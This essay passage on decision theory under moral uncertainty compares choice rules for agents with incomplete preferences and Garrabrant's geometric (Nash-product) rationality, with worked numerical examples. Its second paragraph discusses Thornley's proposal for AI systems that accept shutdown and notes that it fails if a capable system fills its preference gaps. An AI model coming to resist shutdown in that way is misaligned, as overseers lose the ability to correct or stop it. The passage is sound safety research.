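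John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that agents with incomplete preferences follow strictly dominated strategies. One way to make this kind of argument is to treat the agent as a group of subagents, here the moral theories, each of which can veto a change. The subagents could often do better by trading vetoes, so the agent would commit in advance to those trades. The more trades it committed to, the more it would act like an agent with complete preferences.

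*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an article from a 2023 research programme on AI safety, disputes this. It defends Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI systems that accept being shut down. The proposal relies on gaps in the system's preferences, so it would fail if a capable system filled them. The article's choice rule is that the agent picks a plan that it now finds acceptable and that was not strictly dominated earlier. The article proves that an agent that follows this rule and plans ahead reaches only outcomes that were undominated at the start.

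Under this rule, Jenny could end with (9, 9), (10, −10) or (−10, 10), but never with (−9, −9). If she kills the one on Monday, she has to fund the extinction work on Tuesday, but someone who faced only Tuesday's choice could choose either option. Her choices therefore violate separability, as Gustafsson's argument implies for a rule without exchange rates.

Each of her three possible outcomes maximises some weighted sum, so an observer could describe her as having a rate. The article replies that an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal what else it was permitted to do. Its example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it might just as well have gone for the water. Options the agent never foresaw remain a worry, since it can't have planned for them. The article proves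 that, in cases without chance events, the agent never fills any gaps if no new options appear. If some do, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how many gaps it fills.

This seems right as a reply to the claim that consistency requires complete preferences. It is less helpful to someone who wants moral advice, because the rule permits Jenny either to kill the one or to spare them. The proofs also use the same probabilities for all the agent's values, so they cover ordinary news but not arguments about which the theories make different predictions.

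Scott Garrabrant defends an agent that weighs its values against each other but multiplies them instead of adding them. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a reconstruction of his work, shows that the weighted version is the Nash product with a different interpretation. Garrabrant accepts that such an agent violates the independence axiom, but he thinks the axiom is wrong.

Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories, both with a disagreement value of zero. Option A is worth 4 on each theory, and option B is worth 1 on the first and 6 on the second. The product of the two values is 16 for A and 6 for B, so the agent prefers A. Now suppose there is an even chance that it will get option C instead, worth 20 on the first theory and 1 on the second. Planning to take B if it doesn't get C has expected values of 10.5 and 3.5, for a product of 36.75. Planning to take A has expected values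 of 12 and 2.5, for a product of 30. So the agent plans to take B.

If C falls through, a trader can offer to replace B with A for a fee of 0.1 on each theory. An agent that forgot about C would accept, and its overall result would be worth 11.95 and 2.45 on the two theories, which is worse on both than planning on A from the start. According to *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, the agent must remember which lottery it is carrying out. It then keeps B, because the first theory has already benefited from the chance of C. Machina gives the same answer to the child who asks for another toss. An agent that accepts this answer sticks to its plan, so it has no lapse to fix by rewriting itself.

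The geometric agent acts as if it had a fixed exchange rate between the theories, but it calculates that rate from everything it might have faced, while an agent that follows MEC needs to have one already. In this example, when C is possible, dividing credence by gain makes one unit on the second theory worth three on the first, so B beats A by 19 to 16. If C had never been possible, the rate would have been one to one, and A would have won by 8 to 7.

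The calculation also requires a zero point, or disagreement value, for each theory. A plan that falls 3 units short of it on both theories has a product of 9, while a plan that exceeds it by 2 on both has a product of only 4, so the agent has to discard plans that fall short before it multiplies. With more than two theories, it must also decide what would happen if only some of them agreed. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* treats both as open problems. The choice of zero can determine the plan. If the second theory's disagreement value were −10 instead of 0, the products would be 141.75 for planning on B and 150 for planning on A, and the agent would plan on A.
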